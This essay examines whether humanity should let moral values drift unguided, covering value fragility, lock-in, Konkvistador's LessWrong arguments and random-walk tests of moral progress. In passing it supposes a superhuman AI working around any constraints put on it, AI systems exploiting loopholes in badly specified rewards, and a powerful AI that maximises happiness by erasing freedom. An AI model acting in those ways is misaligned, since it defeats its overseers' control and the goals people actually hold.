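# Value drift: should humanity let its moral values change unguided?

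## What do "value drift" and "complex values" mean?

People's views of right and wrong change over time. Migration, trade, war, new technology, new religions and generational change have caused most of that change, and hardly any of it was planned. Philosophers, economists and people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether humanity should let this continue. Since about 2011, part of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Some participants fear that without guidance, human values will change into ones that nobody today would want. Others trust the process, or think that attempts to control it would do more harm. "Value drift" is the usual name for the change that the first group fears, and their fear depends heavily on a second idea, that human values are complex and fragile.

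### Change, progress and drift

Moral change is a difference over time, whether good or bad, in what a society holds to be right, wrong or worth caring about. For example, people in one society might hold that a man must take in a cousin who has lost his farm, find work for a nephew and help to bury a great-aunt. Three generations later, their descendants might think it enough to send such a cousin a sympathetic message.

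Moral progress is moral change for the better, judged by some standard. The descendants have gained individual freedom, since nobody now has to give up a spare room or a marriage because an uncle wants them to, but they may have lost by the standard of how a community treats its unluckiest members. If someone calls the change progress without naming a standard, nobody can check the claim.

*Value drift*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for any change in the values of a person or community, and allows that such change can be desirable. The debate about guiding moral change needs a narrower definition, in which value drift means a change in what people ultimately value that is not a response to reasons or facts they would accept as grounds for it. The duty to the cousin could have vanished because the state introduced pensions and relatives no longer needed the spare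 room. It could have vanished because people noticed that giving jobs to nephews shut out better-qualified strangers, argued about it for decades, and came to care more about fairness than about kin. Or it could have vanished because the young moved to the cities for work, and their children, who never met a cousin, never felt the obligation. Only the last of these is drift, because nobody heard an argument or learned a fact that bore on what cousins deserve.

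Drift in this sense can still be progress. The city grandchildren may have ended up with a fairer morality than their grandparents had, though not because they saw that it was fairer. Drift also differs somewhat from unguided moral change, which social, economic or biological processes bring about while nobody steers them with the moral result in mind. A government that used propaganda to make citizens forget their cousins would cause drift on purpose. A public argument about nepotism that nobody organised could change minds for good reasons, which would be unguided change without drift. In practice the two overlap a great deal, and much of the overlap is cultural evolution, the change in a population's beliefs, norms and values through copying, variation and selection.

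A society can also change its values without dropping any. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) revives the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1967 list of ways values can change. People may acquire or abandon a value, but a value may also gain or lose adherents, move up or down in rank against other values, extend to new objects, or keep its name while the standard for meeting it changes. The duty to relatives, for example, might survive in only a few regions, rank below a career, extend to close friends, or require only a phone call where it once required offering a spare room. The survey question "Is family important to you?" could easily miss that last change.

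Nickel also warns against picturing a society as one mind that swaps old values for new ones. His counterexample is the sexual revolution in the United States. Many African Americans and evangelicals went through different shifts from the one in the dominant story, in which sexual freedom replaced chastity and fidelity. Some values also replace no earlier ones, because the activity they belong to is new. Teenagers on the early Internet, for example, learned to value open access without having held any earlier view of it.

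Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and working time, commonly use "value drift" to mean an individual's loss of altruistic commitment. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, Joey Savoie looked at 38 people he met in his first year in the movement. Of the 16 who had devoted roughly half of their income or effort to it, 9 remained at that level after five years; of the 22 who had devoted roughly a tenth, 8 did. Savoie acknowledges that this was a convenience sample of his own contacts. This kind of drift is a problem of personal resolve, and his remedies are personal too, such as putting money early into a fund that can release it only to charities. A whole society's values, by contrast, can shift completely without anyone changing their mind. The grandmother who took in her cousin may believe in the duty until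 she dies, even though her grandchildren never acquired it.

### Means and ends

Whether the lost duty counts as drift depends partly on whether people had valued it as a means or as an end. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). An instrumental value is something a person wants for what it will lead to, and a terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. For example, a brother wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, and he would fight to keep it from her if he expected it to kill her. He wants her to live for its own sake.

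English has the one verb "want" for both, so Yudkowsky separates them with a small piece of decision theory. An agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome O, and a probability function P(O | A), which gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes action A. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

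Suppose the brother assigns utility 1 to his sister's survival and 0 to her death, and believes her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the drug. If he then comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, and the two probabilities swap, he withholds the drug even though his utility function has not changed. The utility function U represents terminal values. Instrumental values depend on the probabilities P, so they change whenever beliefs about the facts change.

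So the cousins' values need not have drifted when pensions arrived. If people had opened their doors because they wanted no relative to go hungry, pensions are a new fact that makes a different action serve the same end. If they have stopped minding whether relatives go hungry, U has changed, and no fact about pensions accounts for it. Even a changed end is not automatically drift, because people sometimes revise their ends for reasons, for instance when they first see that two things they care about conflict. Yudkowsky's model doesn't cover such revisions, since it takes the utility function as given, and he offers it only as an absurdly simple first version.

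People often cannot tell their terminal values from their instrumental ones. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain barely distinguishes them, so that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel alike as moral beliefs, and even "reducing crime" looks like an end until one asks what is so bad about crime. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry for AI researchers, leaves open whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. *Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) explains that part of the confusion arises because a means that reliably accompanies an end in ordinary circumstances is easy to mistake for the end. Gloor recommends thought experiments that separate the two. For example, if a rare species of rodent could disappear without affecting anything else, anyone who still minded would seem to value biodiversity for itself. The same test for the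 cousins would be to abolish the pensions and see whether the doors open again.

Means can also turn into ends. For example, a family might keep holding its yearly gathering after everyone has forgotten that the purpose was to find out who needed help. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), once a proxy for something valuable becomes the core objective, people tend to maximise the proxy, much as AI systems exploit loopholes in a badly specified reward. The AI Alignment Forum entry traces human ends in general to a similar switch. Friendship, love and curiosity helped our ancestors to reproduce, and people now want them whether or not they lead to children.

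### Complexity and fragility

How much value drift matters depends on what could be lost. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom and adventure. Most of these values do not reduce to one another, even though they may appear to. For example, a little more freedom makes people a little happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might grant some. A very powerful one would instead produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom, because that would achieve its goal more effectively.

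The complexity thesis generalises from this. It holds that human values consist of many separate things that no simple principle generates. In technical terms, they have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that could specify them would be long. Part of the case is a counting argument. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings of data, so almost no long string has a short description, and we should expect attempts to reduce value to pleasure, or to anything else, to fail. But this argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, which have plenty of structure. The article itself treats truth-finding as a skill with a simple core (preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence), and anyone relying on the counting argument alone would have wrongly expected that skill to be complex.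 Frankena's list is stronger evidence. It makes complexity plausible but doesn't prove it, and the article acknowledges that nobody can settle the thesis without first settling what moral claims are about.

Fragility is the stronger claim. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a shorter wiki page with the same title, compares it to a telephone number: someone who dials nine digits out of ten correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the friend they were calling. The classic statement is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Its central claim is that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. ("Metamorals" are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.)

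His main example is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except this one and can shape the future as it likes. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. We would find that future worthless, even though every moment is excellent by the mind's own standards. He also describes a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether it has discovered or loved anything, and one that makes real discoveries but leaves nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether the second is possible. He says there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, though not every loss would be. Eleven days earlier, *In Praise of Boredom* had named three candidates: sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

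Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that any successful mind would need boredom because it has to explore. He answers that a mind that valued novelty only as a means would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option it had found. He considers the human desire for steady novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of our evolution.

This is a vivid case for the possibility that values are fragile, but he does not present it as a proof. He writes that the full defence relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts, which he assumes the reader knows. The argument also has a gap when applied to society instead of AI. Each of the minds he imagines lacks one value entirely and pursues the others with enormous power. Social change more often weakens a value, in some people more than in others, and leaves nobody with the power to remake the universe around the values that remain.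 A society that grew somewhat less fond of novelty might just be somewhat duller. If there is a point beyond which losing values is catastrophic, the thought experiments do not show how close ordinary drift would bring us to it. Anyone who uses fragility to argue against unguided moral change has to establish that separately.

### Better by whose standard?

The repeated perfect experience is worthless by present human standards, but the mind that chose it would not object to it. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that a criterion of improvement would be "physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone." Whether "better values" can then mean anything more than "closer to ours" depends on an old dispute in philosophy.

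Moral realists believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. For them, better values are values closer to those truths, a whole society can be wrong about what it owes to cousins, and a moral change can be a discovery or a mistake, much as a change in astronomy can. (A realist can accept Yudkowsky's remark about brains, since our knowledge of arithmetic is in our brains too, though arithmetic isn't about them.) Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, so for them the standard has to come from somebody's values, either the ones people hold now or the ones they would hold if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want under such conditions, uses the second kind of standard. Nickel finds a similar split among theories of moral progress. In realist theories, humanity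 gradually approaches universal moral truths, while the pragmatist philosopher Philip Kitcher counts a change as progress when it makes moral arrangements more acceptable to dissidents in an ideal conversation.

The dispute affects what a society could lose through drift. If realism is true, drift can lead a society away from the moral truth, and a later generation might recover it through inquiry. If anti-realism is true, the grandparents condemn the new indifference to cousins, the grandchildren see nothing wrong with it, and no fact independent of their views settles who is right. Realists face their own difficulty in debunking explanations, which account for why people hold a moral belief without requiring it to be true. City life explains why the grandchildren feel no duty to a cousin, and village life explains equally well why the grandparents do, whether or not the duty exists.

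### Lock-in

Someone alarmed by drift might want to stop values from changing altogether, but that risks value lock-in. *Value lock-in*, another Effective Altruism Forum entry, defines this as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be changed, even if they are mistaken. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that treats lock-in as a matter of degree. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. MacAskill avoids calling such a change impossible because rulers may be able to change their values but never do so.

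Values could become locked in without anyone intending it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson describes two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and forbid deviation. Or, in a stable universe, decentralised competition could continue until the values best suited to winning it had become the most common. In the second case, values could drift for a very long time before they stopped changing.

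## What is the argument against leaving moral change unguided?

How much we should worry about centuries of further moral drift depends on what causes it. In 2011 and 2012, a pseudonymous LessWrong user called Konkvistador argued that nobody knows what causes it, and that liking the results so far is a poor reason to let it continue. He did so in two informal texts, a comment under an interview about AI and a rough draft posted for criticism.

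### An interview about Friendly AI

On 15 September 2011 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, published an interview with its new researcher Luke Muehlhauser. He discussed Friendly AI, meaning AI that is smarter than humans and benefits society. Muehlhauser thought such an AI would eventually find a way around any constraints, so it would have to want what people want. But he doubted that programmers should simply copy people's wants from their brains. For example, he wanted to eat salty food all day, but he wished he didn't and did not want an AI to feed it to him. He also said humanity had probably not reached the end of its moral development, so nobody should fix present values in place. He thought an AI should care about what people would want if they knew more, were more rational and "were more morally developed".

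The dispute began when a reader on LessWrong asked what "human moral development" was. Another user pointed to the end of slavery and the refusal to allow rape within marriage. The user wrote that these were improvements for reasons beyond people now believing in them, and that moral development was the process that produced them. Konkvistador replied that this meant trusting a "mysterious process" because its output so far happened to please the people it had produced. He asked why that should inspire enough confidence to have "a godlike AI" imitate the process.

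An AI makes unguided change riskier because it could run such a process much faster than history does, and then act on the result with more power than any society has had. Konkvistador expected a Friendly AI built on the values of the year 2400 to differ from one built on the values of 2012, and he wrote that he would be "rather pissed" if the later one got the universe. He also thought his fellow users were inconsistent, because they worked on Friendly AI in the belief that a powerful AI would surely not become moral on its own, yet assumed that human societies would have done so even if evolution or written history had taken a different course. He remarked in 2012 that if societies do improve on their own, the problem of Friendly AI is nearly solved, since someone need only work out how to fit emulated human minds (minds copied onto computers) into society and let it carry on.

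Muehlhauser could have answered Konkvistador's objection, however. What people would want if they knew more depends on facts and reasons, whereas what people will want in 2400 depends on everything that happens in the meantime, including wars, migrations and fashions. An AI could extrapolate from facts and reasons without imitating history, which is roughly the aim of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The objection works against the proposal only if "more morally developed" means further along the path that history has been taking. Muehlhauser did not say what he meant by the phrase, and elsewhere in MIRI's interview he listed whether moral progress exists as a question in metaethics, the study of what moral terms mean and whether moral facts exist.

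### The author and his politics

The evidence that Konkvistador wrote both texts is indirect but good, since both open with a link to *List of public drafts on LessWrong*, where he listed his own drafts. He wrote the comment on the day of the interview or soon after, and posted *Public Draft On Moral progress* (2012) in LessWrong's open thread for late August 2012, apparently on the 18th. Much of the draft reproduces an earlier exchange from an *Irrationality Game* thread, where users state beliefs they expect others to find irrational and give a probability for each. He had retracted his side of that exchange because he suspected a troll had started the thread, but he still thought the arguments were worth developing.

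He later noted that he had adapted the 2011 comment for More Right, a group blog he helped to found. More Right belonged to the anti-democratic right. *More Right launched* quotes its founders' self-description, which offered a home for "right wing ideas in general" and praised nineteenth-century critics of democracy. Scott Alexander's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) treats one of its bloggers, Michael Anissimov, as a representative of the neoreactionary movement. (Anissimov had also conducted the interview with Muehlhauser.) The argument does not depend on these politics, since a socialist who feared that her great-grandchildren would stop caring about equality could use every step of it.

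### The argument step by step

Konkvistador never set the argument out in order. Put together from both texts, it runs as follows:

1. Moral values have changed greatly over the centuries.
2. We approve of the changes because we hold the values that they produced.
3. We do not know what mechanism produced them.
4. Nothing shows that this mechanism selects for what we care about.
5. Our values are complex, so most changes that do not track them lose something.

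Conclusion: we should be very cautious about future moral change, and should not hand over our future "value edits" to the process behind it.

The step about approval is that any society tends to see its own past as moral progress. City people who no longer feel bound to take in a cousin see a history that led from obligation to freedom. If village morality had spread instead, their counterparts would see a history that led from selfishness to loyalty, and would feel just as strongly that things had come out right. Konkvistador suspected that known biases explain part of this feeling. People can invent a convincing story for almost any sequence of events once they know how it ended. The halo effect, in which liking one feature of a thing makes its other features look better, might make a merely familiar morality feel superior. He pointed out that North Korean society also tells its history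 as a rise to its present state, and that the story feels just as good from the inside.

Yudkowsky observed in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) that even a random walk through possible values would look like progress to people who judged the past by how far its values were from their own. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky later reported a related complaint. He had recommended making decisions that would look good in hindsight after a great deal of moral progress, and some readers asked why they should care about the verdict of future people who would simply have different views.

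None of this makes the approval mistaken. People accept arithmetic because they were taught it at school, and it is still correct. But they can check it by counting pebbles, and Konkvistador's challenge is to name a comparable way to check moral views.

He stressed ignorance of the mechanism because nobody can predict where it leads without knowing it. As an example of a change under way, he quoted an observation that economic pressure was leading more American families to house several generations under one roof. They did so to keep up a way of life they valued, but the arrangement could in time make Americans less mobile and more devoted to family, and so alter the values they were trying to protect. A LessWrong comment from about 2014, evidently also his, illustrates the point with a more lurid scenario. Very persuasive advocates of flaying people alive land in Central Park, while polyamory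 goes on spreading. Most LessWrong users of the time would have deplored the flaying and welcomed the polyamory. Twenty years later, they would see young people favouring both and wonder whether this revealed something important about morality. Konkvistador thought it would show only that the young are quick to pick up whatever is winning.

The burden of proof is on the optimist if nothing shows that the mechanism selects for what we care about. Konkvistador added that a process that reliably improved morality would have to be at least as strong, over a few centuries, as genetic evolution and the competition between ideas, since otherwise they would overwhelm it. He saw no reason to believe in anything so strong. He also opened the 2012 draft by stating flatly that there has been no moral progress in the past 250 years, but his premises don't support that, because someone who doesn't know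 the mechanism can't know that it failed to track what matters. His premises justify agnosticism about the past and caution about the future.

The complexity of human values turns this caution into an expectation of loss. Suppose people care about ten separate things, and each independently has a 95% chance of surviving a century of untracked change. The chance that all ten survive the century is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After five centuries it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, and the model doesn't let lost values return, so it illustrates only why having many values makes some loss likely, not how bad the loss would be. Konkvistador mentions complexity only in passing, in a remark about evolution, and otherwise relies on his readers' familiarity with Yudkowsky's work.

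In another LessWrong discussion, one user objected that a mixture of progress and drift is still a net improvement unless the starting point is special. It is special by the standards of the people living at that point, because its values are their own. A random change in values moves the world away from what they want, and only a change that corrects one of their mistakes moves it closer. The objection succeeds if the corrections outweigh the random changes, but it includes no estimate of either.

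Konkvistador thought that how we should see people on the "wrong side of history" depends on which of these accounts is right. If morality has steadily improved, they made an error in reasoning and ought to get over it. If values merely became more like ours, they watched the world abandon everything they cared about, and the same may happen to us. He expected that we would one day have the tools to control moral change, and would then probably abandon the present process unless it turned out to have remarkable properties. But he admitted that "we" is misleading, because the society that gets the tools might by then have values that horrify us.

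### Thumbs and evolution

Konkvistador likes many of the moral changes of the past 250 years but doesn't want to leave morality to whatever caused them. Similarly, he likes having opposable thumbs but is uncomfortable with letting evolution shape humans any further. He writes that people should shape themselves instead, so that evolution "doesn't grind down our complex values".

Natural selection spreads whatever traits lead to more descendants. Among our ancestors, these included hands that could grip a tool and parents' love for their children. If indifferent parents began to leave more descendants than loving ones, selection would favour indifference just as readily. For this reason, some LessWrong users call evolution Azathoth, after the mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Konkvistador found it strange that people who are horrified by evolution feel safe with moral change.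 Evolution has also produced results that people like so much that they often credit a benevolent God with them.

He jokingly proposed naming the process behind moral change after Yidhra, a goddess from the same body of fiction. She appears as a beautiful young woman, and her worshippers gain immortality by merging with her, though they become somewhat like her. His point was that anyone who lets the process rewrite their values will always see progress, because they will have stopped caring about whatever it removed.

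The comparison shows that a process can produce things we value without aiming at them, so past results alone are weak grounds for trust. But it cannot show that moral change is indifferent to what we value. Biologists know what natural selection favours, so they can say that human happiness is not its criterion. Konkvistador says that we lack the equivalent knowledge about morality, so he cannot infer from natural selection that moral change is indifferent too.

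To some extent, people also use their existing values to choose new ones. Genetic mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, but people campaigned against slavery partly because they thought it cruel, and others could examine their reasons. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) goes further, arguing that identifiable mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement. Historians would have to determine how much moral change comes from reasons and how much from birth rates, wealth and conquest, because analogies cannot settle this.

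In other respects morality is a harder case than thumbs. Someone can confirm that thumbs are useful by trying to open a jar without them. To check whether modern morality is better than what came before, people have to use moral judgement, which the same unguided process has shaped. Guiding the change deliberately is also harder. Parents who could edit a child's genes would judge the result by their own values, but a society that edits its values must judge the result by either the old values or the new ones.

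### Replies on LessWrong

In the exchange that the 2012 draft reproduces, one user claimed that successful predictions could confirm moral progress. People have become less tolerant of violence, of acts without consent, of blaming victims and of standing by while others suffer. If this is progress, the user argued, then over the next one to four centuries most people will become vegetarian, jails will seem needlessly brutal, contempt for the poor will fade, and our descendants will condemn us for giving so little to charity, and to the wrong causes. If all this happened, the user said, moral progress would be "flat-out confirmed".

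Konkvistador answered that he does not think he should be a vegetarian, so a future in which everyone has to be one makes him uneasy at best. He would also like some violence to remain acceptable, since he finds completely non-violent minds rather inhuman. He suspected that the long decline in violence documented in psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* came from biological changes as humans domesticated themselves. On blaming victims, he thought the twentieth century had mostly swapped one set of scapegoats for another. Above all, he saw no reason why a trend should oblige anyone to follow it.

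He is right about the trend. A successful prediction would be evidence that moral change has a direction, but a society could just as predictably become crueller. He only suspects that self-domestication explains the trend, and he offers no evidence. His answer about vegetarianism is also too quick. "If I thought that was great I'd already be vegetarian, duh," he writes, as though his present opinion settled what he values. But he might be wrong about how much animals suffer, and might change his mind if he found out. In that case the vegetarians of 2400 would be closer to his values than he is. Another user objected to the prediction on the grounds that trends can conflict. Stopping terrible things while they are happening often takes violence, so a society that grows less tolerant of both violence and standing by will eventually have to choose between them.

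A user in the 2011 thread offered a mechanism, writing that making friends with people of other nationalities or ethnic groups reliably makes people less nationalist or racist and protects them against later experiences that might make them more so. Konkvistador replied that he did not see why turning more and more outsiders into insiders is always objectively better, and that he was not even sure it was happening. This does not address the best part of the suggestion. If contact reduces prejudice because people find out that foreigners are not what they had imagined, then at least some moral change responds to facts. Another participant asked whether persuading a racist that all humans are people changes his utility function. It need not, because he may always have thought that people deserve decent treatment and been wrong about who counts as a person. Moral change of this kind is not drift,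 though it is unclear how much of history fits this description.

Someone else asked why a parallel argument would not also discredit scientific progress, since we approve of modern science from within a culture that it has shaped. One user replied, "Because airplanes fly." Even a medieval monk who rejected every principle of aerodynamics could see an aeroplane pass overhead. Another user thought morality might have a weaker test of this kind, and argued that we are justified in thinking our morality better than our predecessors' if we can explain ours better than they could explain theirs. That would be a real advantage if the explanations rested on facts and arguments that people in the past would have recognised, but the reasoning would be circular again if they rested on modern moral assumptions.

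In 2012 another user estimated a roughly 95% chance that "moral progress" means only change in the speaker's preferred direction. Konkvistador disagreed. He tentatively thinks moral progress is a coherent idea, because people who acquire more true beliefs and think about them clearly might discover that some of their values contradict each other or are unreachable, and stop pursuing them. He is inclined to think that no society has yet experienced it, but he allows for exceptions, such as a medieval European society that might have changed between 700 and 1100 in ways its earlier members would have approved of if they had known more and thought longer. He thinks philosophers before the Enlightenment sometimes took existing values and "fixed them up", though they also produced plenty of harmful philosophy that altered values under outside pressure. By this test, people in the past could have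 been wrong by their own standards, so moral change need not always be a loss for them.

### Facts and values in the premises

Moral values have changed historically, and nobody in either thread disputed this. What changed them and why people approve of the result are empirical questions, but whether that approval still counts as evidence is a philosophical one. Whether the mechanism selects for what we care about is only partly empirical, because researchers could find out which values spread but not which are worth caring about. Psychologists might find out how many separate things people value, but they would need a moral standard to call the disappearance of one of them a loss. Konkvistador uses his own present values as that standard, and no discovery about how morality changes could oblige anyone else to do the same.

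## Could we tell moral progress from a random walk?

Konkvistador's argument assumes that we approve of past moral changes because we hold the values they produced. Yudkowsky raised the same suspicion three years earlier in *Is Morality Preference?* (2008), a dialogue between two invented characters. Obert, who believes in moral progress, points to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that a random walk would also look like progress.

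Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Whither Moral Progress?*, considers the easy answer to Subhan that people do not think they are morally perfect. Yudkowsky was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, and he could imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns ours for not freezing the ones that died in captivity. But he concedes that this shows only that people expect progress. They may be making the same mistake as someone who charts how much each past age differed from the present, sees the difference keep shrinking, and predicts that the future will differ from the present even less than the present itself does.

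He asks believers in progress to show that moral change has had a direction, and to explain how people who lack a moral ideal come to have it. Naming a favourite ideal does neither. If progress is simply the growth of democracy, believers still have to explain how people with no notion that democracy was good invented it.

### How a random walk looks from its end

Suppose a society's values are a list of d numbers, each recording how much people care about one thing, such as helping cousins or avenging insults. In every generation each number moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has variance s² (the average squared size of the change). The changes are independent, so their variances add up. Between generation t and the present generation T, each number accumulates a variance of s²·(T − t), and adding up all d numbers gives the expected squared distance:

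E[distance²] = d·s²·(T − t).

With d = 100 values and s = 0.1 per generation, d·s² equals 1, so the typical distance from present values is the square root of the number of generations. It is about 3.2 ten generations back, 2.2 five back and 1.0 one back. People who score the past by its closeness to their own values would see some 250 years of steady improvement. People ten generations ago would have seen the same kind of improvement leading up to their own time, and would have judged the changes since then to be a decline. The typical distance from our values also grows again after the present, and will be back at 3.2 ten generations from now.

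These are averages, and how far a single history deviates from them depends on the number of values. With one value and normally distributed changes, the people of ten generations ago would be closer to us than those of five generations ago about 35% of the time, so history would often seem to go backwards. With 100 values, this happens roughly once in a million histories. Konkvistador used the complexity of human values to argue that unguided change will lose something, but complexity also makes a random history look much more like progress.

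A historian might hope to do better by looking for the main direction of change instead of measuring distances. The standard tool is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. If most of the moral change of the last thousand years lay along a single line, running perhaps from obedience to individual freedom, that would seem hard to attribute to chance. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a purely random walk has the same feature. They were studying how neural networks change during training, but the result holds for any random walk with many steps and far more dimensions than steps. The k-th component accounts for a share of the variance equal to

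6 / (π²·k²),

which is about 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The reason is that a random walk adds up its steps, which makes slow movements much larger than quick ones. Over the whole walk, the main patterns of movement are cosine waves that complete one half-cycle, two half-cycles, three and so on, with variances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, .... Dividing each of these by their sum, π²/6, gives the formula. The first pattern is half a cosine wave, which goes from one extreme to the other without turning back. So a historian with records on hundreds of moral questions over twenty or thirty generations could find one dominant line of change, with society moving steadily along it from beginning to end, even if every step had been random.

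### Signs of a real direction

In a directed process, values move a distance m in the same direction every generation, in addition to changing randomly. The expected squared distance over k generations is then d·s²·k + m²·k². The typical distance due to random changes grows with the square root of time, while the distance due to directed movement grows in proportion to time. The table gives typical distances for the same 100 values.

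| Generations | No push | Weak push (m = 0.1) | Strong push (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 51.0 |

Nobody could detect the weak push by measuring distance over ten generations, but over a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, it accounts for half of the squared distance. Distinguishing slow moral progress from chance therefore requires very long records. Few societies have records from 500 BC that would let us measure how much people cared about their cousins.

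The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has twice sketched a test for telling moral progress from a random walk. In *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* (2012), he proposed choosing twelve moral issues that philosophers have discussed since ancient times and charting their average opinion on each, era by era. He simulated what the charts might look like. In the random version, opinion on each issue moved by up to 0.3 in either direction per period. The progressive version added a push of 0.1 per period towards a target. The progressive lines mostly ran one way, with their extremes at the beginning and the end. He described the random lines as no more likely to reach their extremes at the ends than in the middle.

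The contrast is less clear than his charts suggest. A push of 0.1 is large compared with random steps of that size, and it overtakes them after about three periods. Real moral progress might be much slower. Random walks also tend to reach their extremes near their start or finish. By a theorem called the arcsine law, a long random walk has about a 41% chance of reaching its highest point in the first or last tenth of its course, compared with 20% if all times were equally likely. So a chart on which many issues start at one extreme and finish near the other is weaker evidence of a direction than it appears.

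In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), Schwitzgebel looks for more than a trend, since a random walk can also produce one. He imagines 26 values, each on a scale from −1 to +1. If history converges on moral truth, and the right position on one value is +0.8, then societies that start near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and a society that starts at −0.6 should move toward it, with some setbacks. In a random walk, no position is hard to leave, and trends run in both directions. A historian could check, for example, whether societies that come to value democratic representation tend to keep valuing it.

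Momentum makes trends within one society hard to interpret. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that if a society moving in some direction is likely to keep going, an arbitrary early turn can grow into what looks like an arc. Momentum and a constant push both make neighbouring steps correlate, but only a constant push keeps distant steps correlated. If each generation carries over half of the previous generation's movement, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring steps and about 0.001 between steps ten generations apart.

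Schwitzgebel proposes comparing societies. If two societies drift randomly and independently among 100 values, their paths will almost always be nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them is typically within about 0.1 of zero), so chance would be a poor explanation if they moved in similar directions. The societies must be independent, though, because if one conquers or copies the other, the same random change shows up in both.

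Some readers of *Whither Moral Progress?* proposed the simpler test of counting how often societies reverse a moral judgement, since a random process should reverse more often than a directed one. Another reader replied that people try not to return to a state they have already rejected. A society that only avoided its own past would therefore make few reversals, even if its values had no overall direction.

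### Improvement without a trend, and trends without improvement

If a survey of many independent societies found their moral values changing in a common direction, that would be as good evidence of steady moral decline as of progress. Schwitzgebel accepted this when a reader raised it in 2012, and he called a consistent direction at best a necessary condition of progress. Another reader imagined a repressive government steadily entrenching the subordination of women over two centuries, which would produce a long, consistent trend without anyone learning anything about morality. In 2025 Schwitzgebel added a suggestion from François Kammerer that capitalism might produce its own long-term trend, though not a moral one.

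It isn't even clear that moral progress requires a consistent direction. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that values have become more liberal over history because liberalism is objectively correct. Hanson objects in *Testing Moral Progress* that a rational person's estimates should follow a random walk as new information arrives. If I already know that tomorrow's evidence will make me think better of democracy, I should think better of it today. A predictable trend therefore suggests that people are responding to something other than new evidence, and Hanson notes that one of the main ways national values differ correlates strongly with national wealth.

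Hanson is right about ideal reasoners, who cannot predict the direction of their own corrections. But someone who already knew the answer could predict it, because evidence tends on average to move such reasoners towards the truth. Real people also resist evidence, and societies often change their views only as the young replace the old, so slow learning could easily produce a trend. Historians therefore can't tell whether a society is learning just from whether its values follow a trend. They would need to know what changed people's minds.

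One LessWrong contributor went further and argued that nobody could have evidence of moral improvement even in principle, because evidence for a hypothesis has to be something that could have turned out otherwise. He challenged readers to describe a history in which society as a whole would now judge the values of some centuries ago to be better than its own, and would keep that view for a hundred years without adopting them. He thought this was impossible, because a society that agreed other values were better would already hold them, and so people would believe in progress whatever had happened.

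He explained moral change by economics rather than progress, arguing that moral advances succeed when they benefit those in power. On his account, Christianity let rulers exploit people without large armies to hold them down, and societies stopped honouring men for fighting once weapons became too destructive and cities too crowded. Other users disputed much of his history, including his claim that the American North turned against slavery because its short growing season made slaves a poor investment. But even if he were right about the causes, the changes could still have been improvements. A king who banned duels only because he needed living officers would still have made the officers better off.

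The best reply to the argument about evidence was that the same reasoning would rule out progress in scientific knowledge, an objection Konkvistador also faced. People have evidence of that progress from outside checks, such as aeroplanes that fly, so the argument proves less than the contributor thought. Morality, however, has no obvious equivalent to these checks. Another user suggested that people have standards for how their values should change. Someone may welcome a change that came from long thought but reject the same change if an enemy manipulated them into it, and they can apply that standard to past changes as well as future ones.

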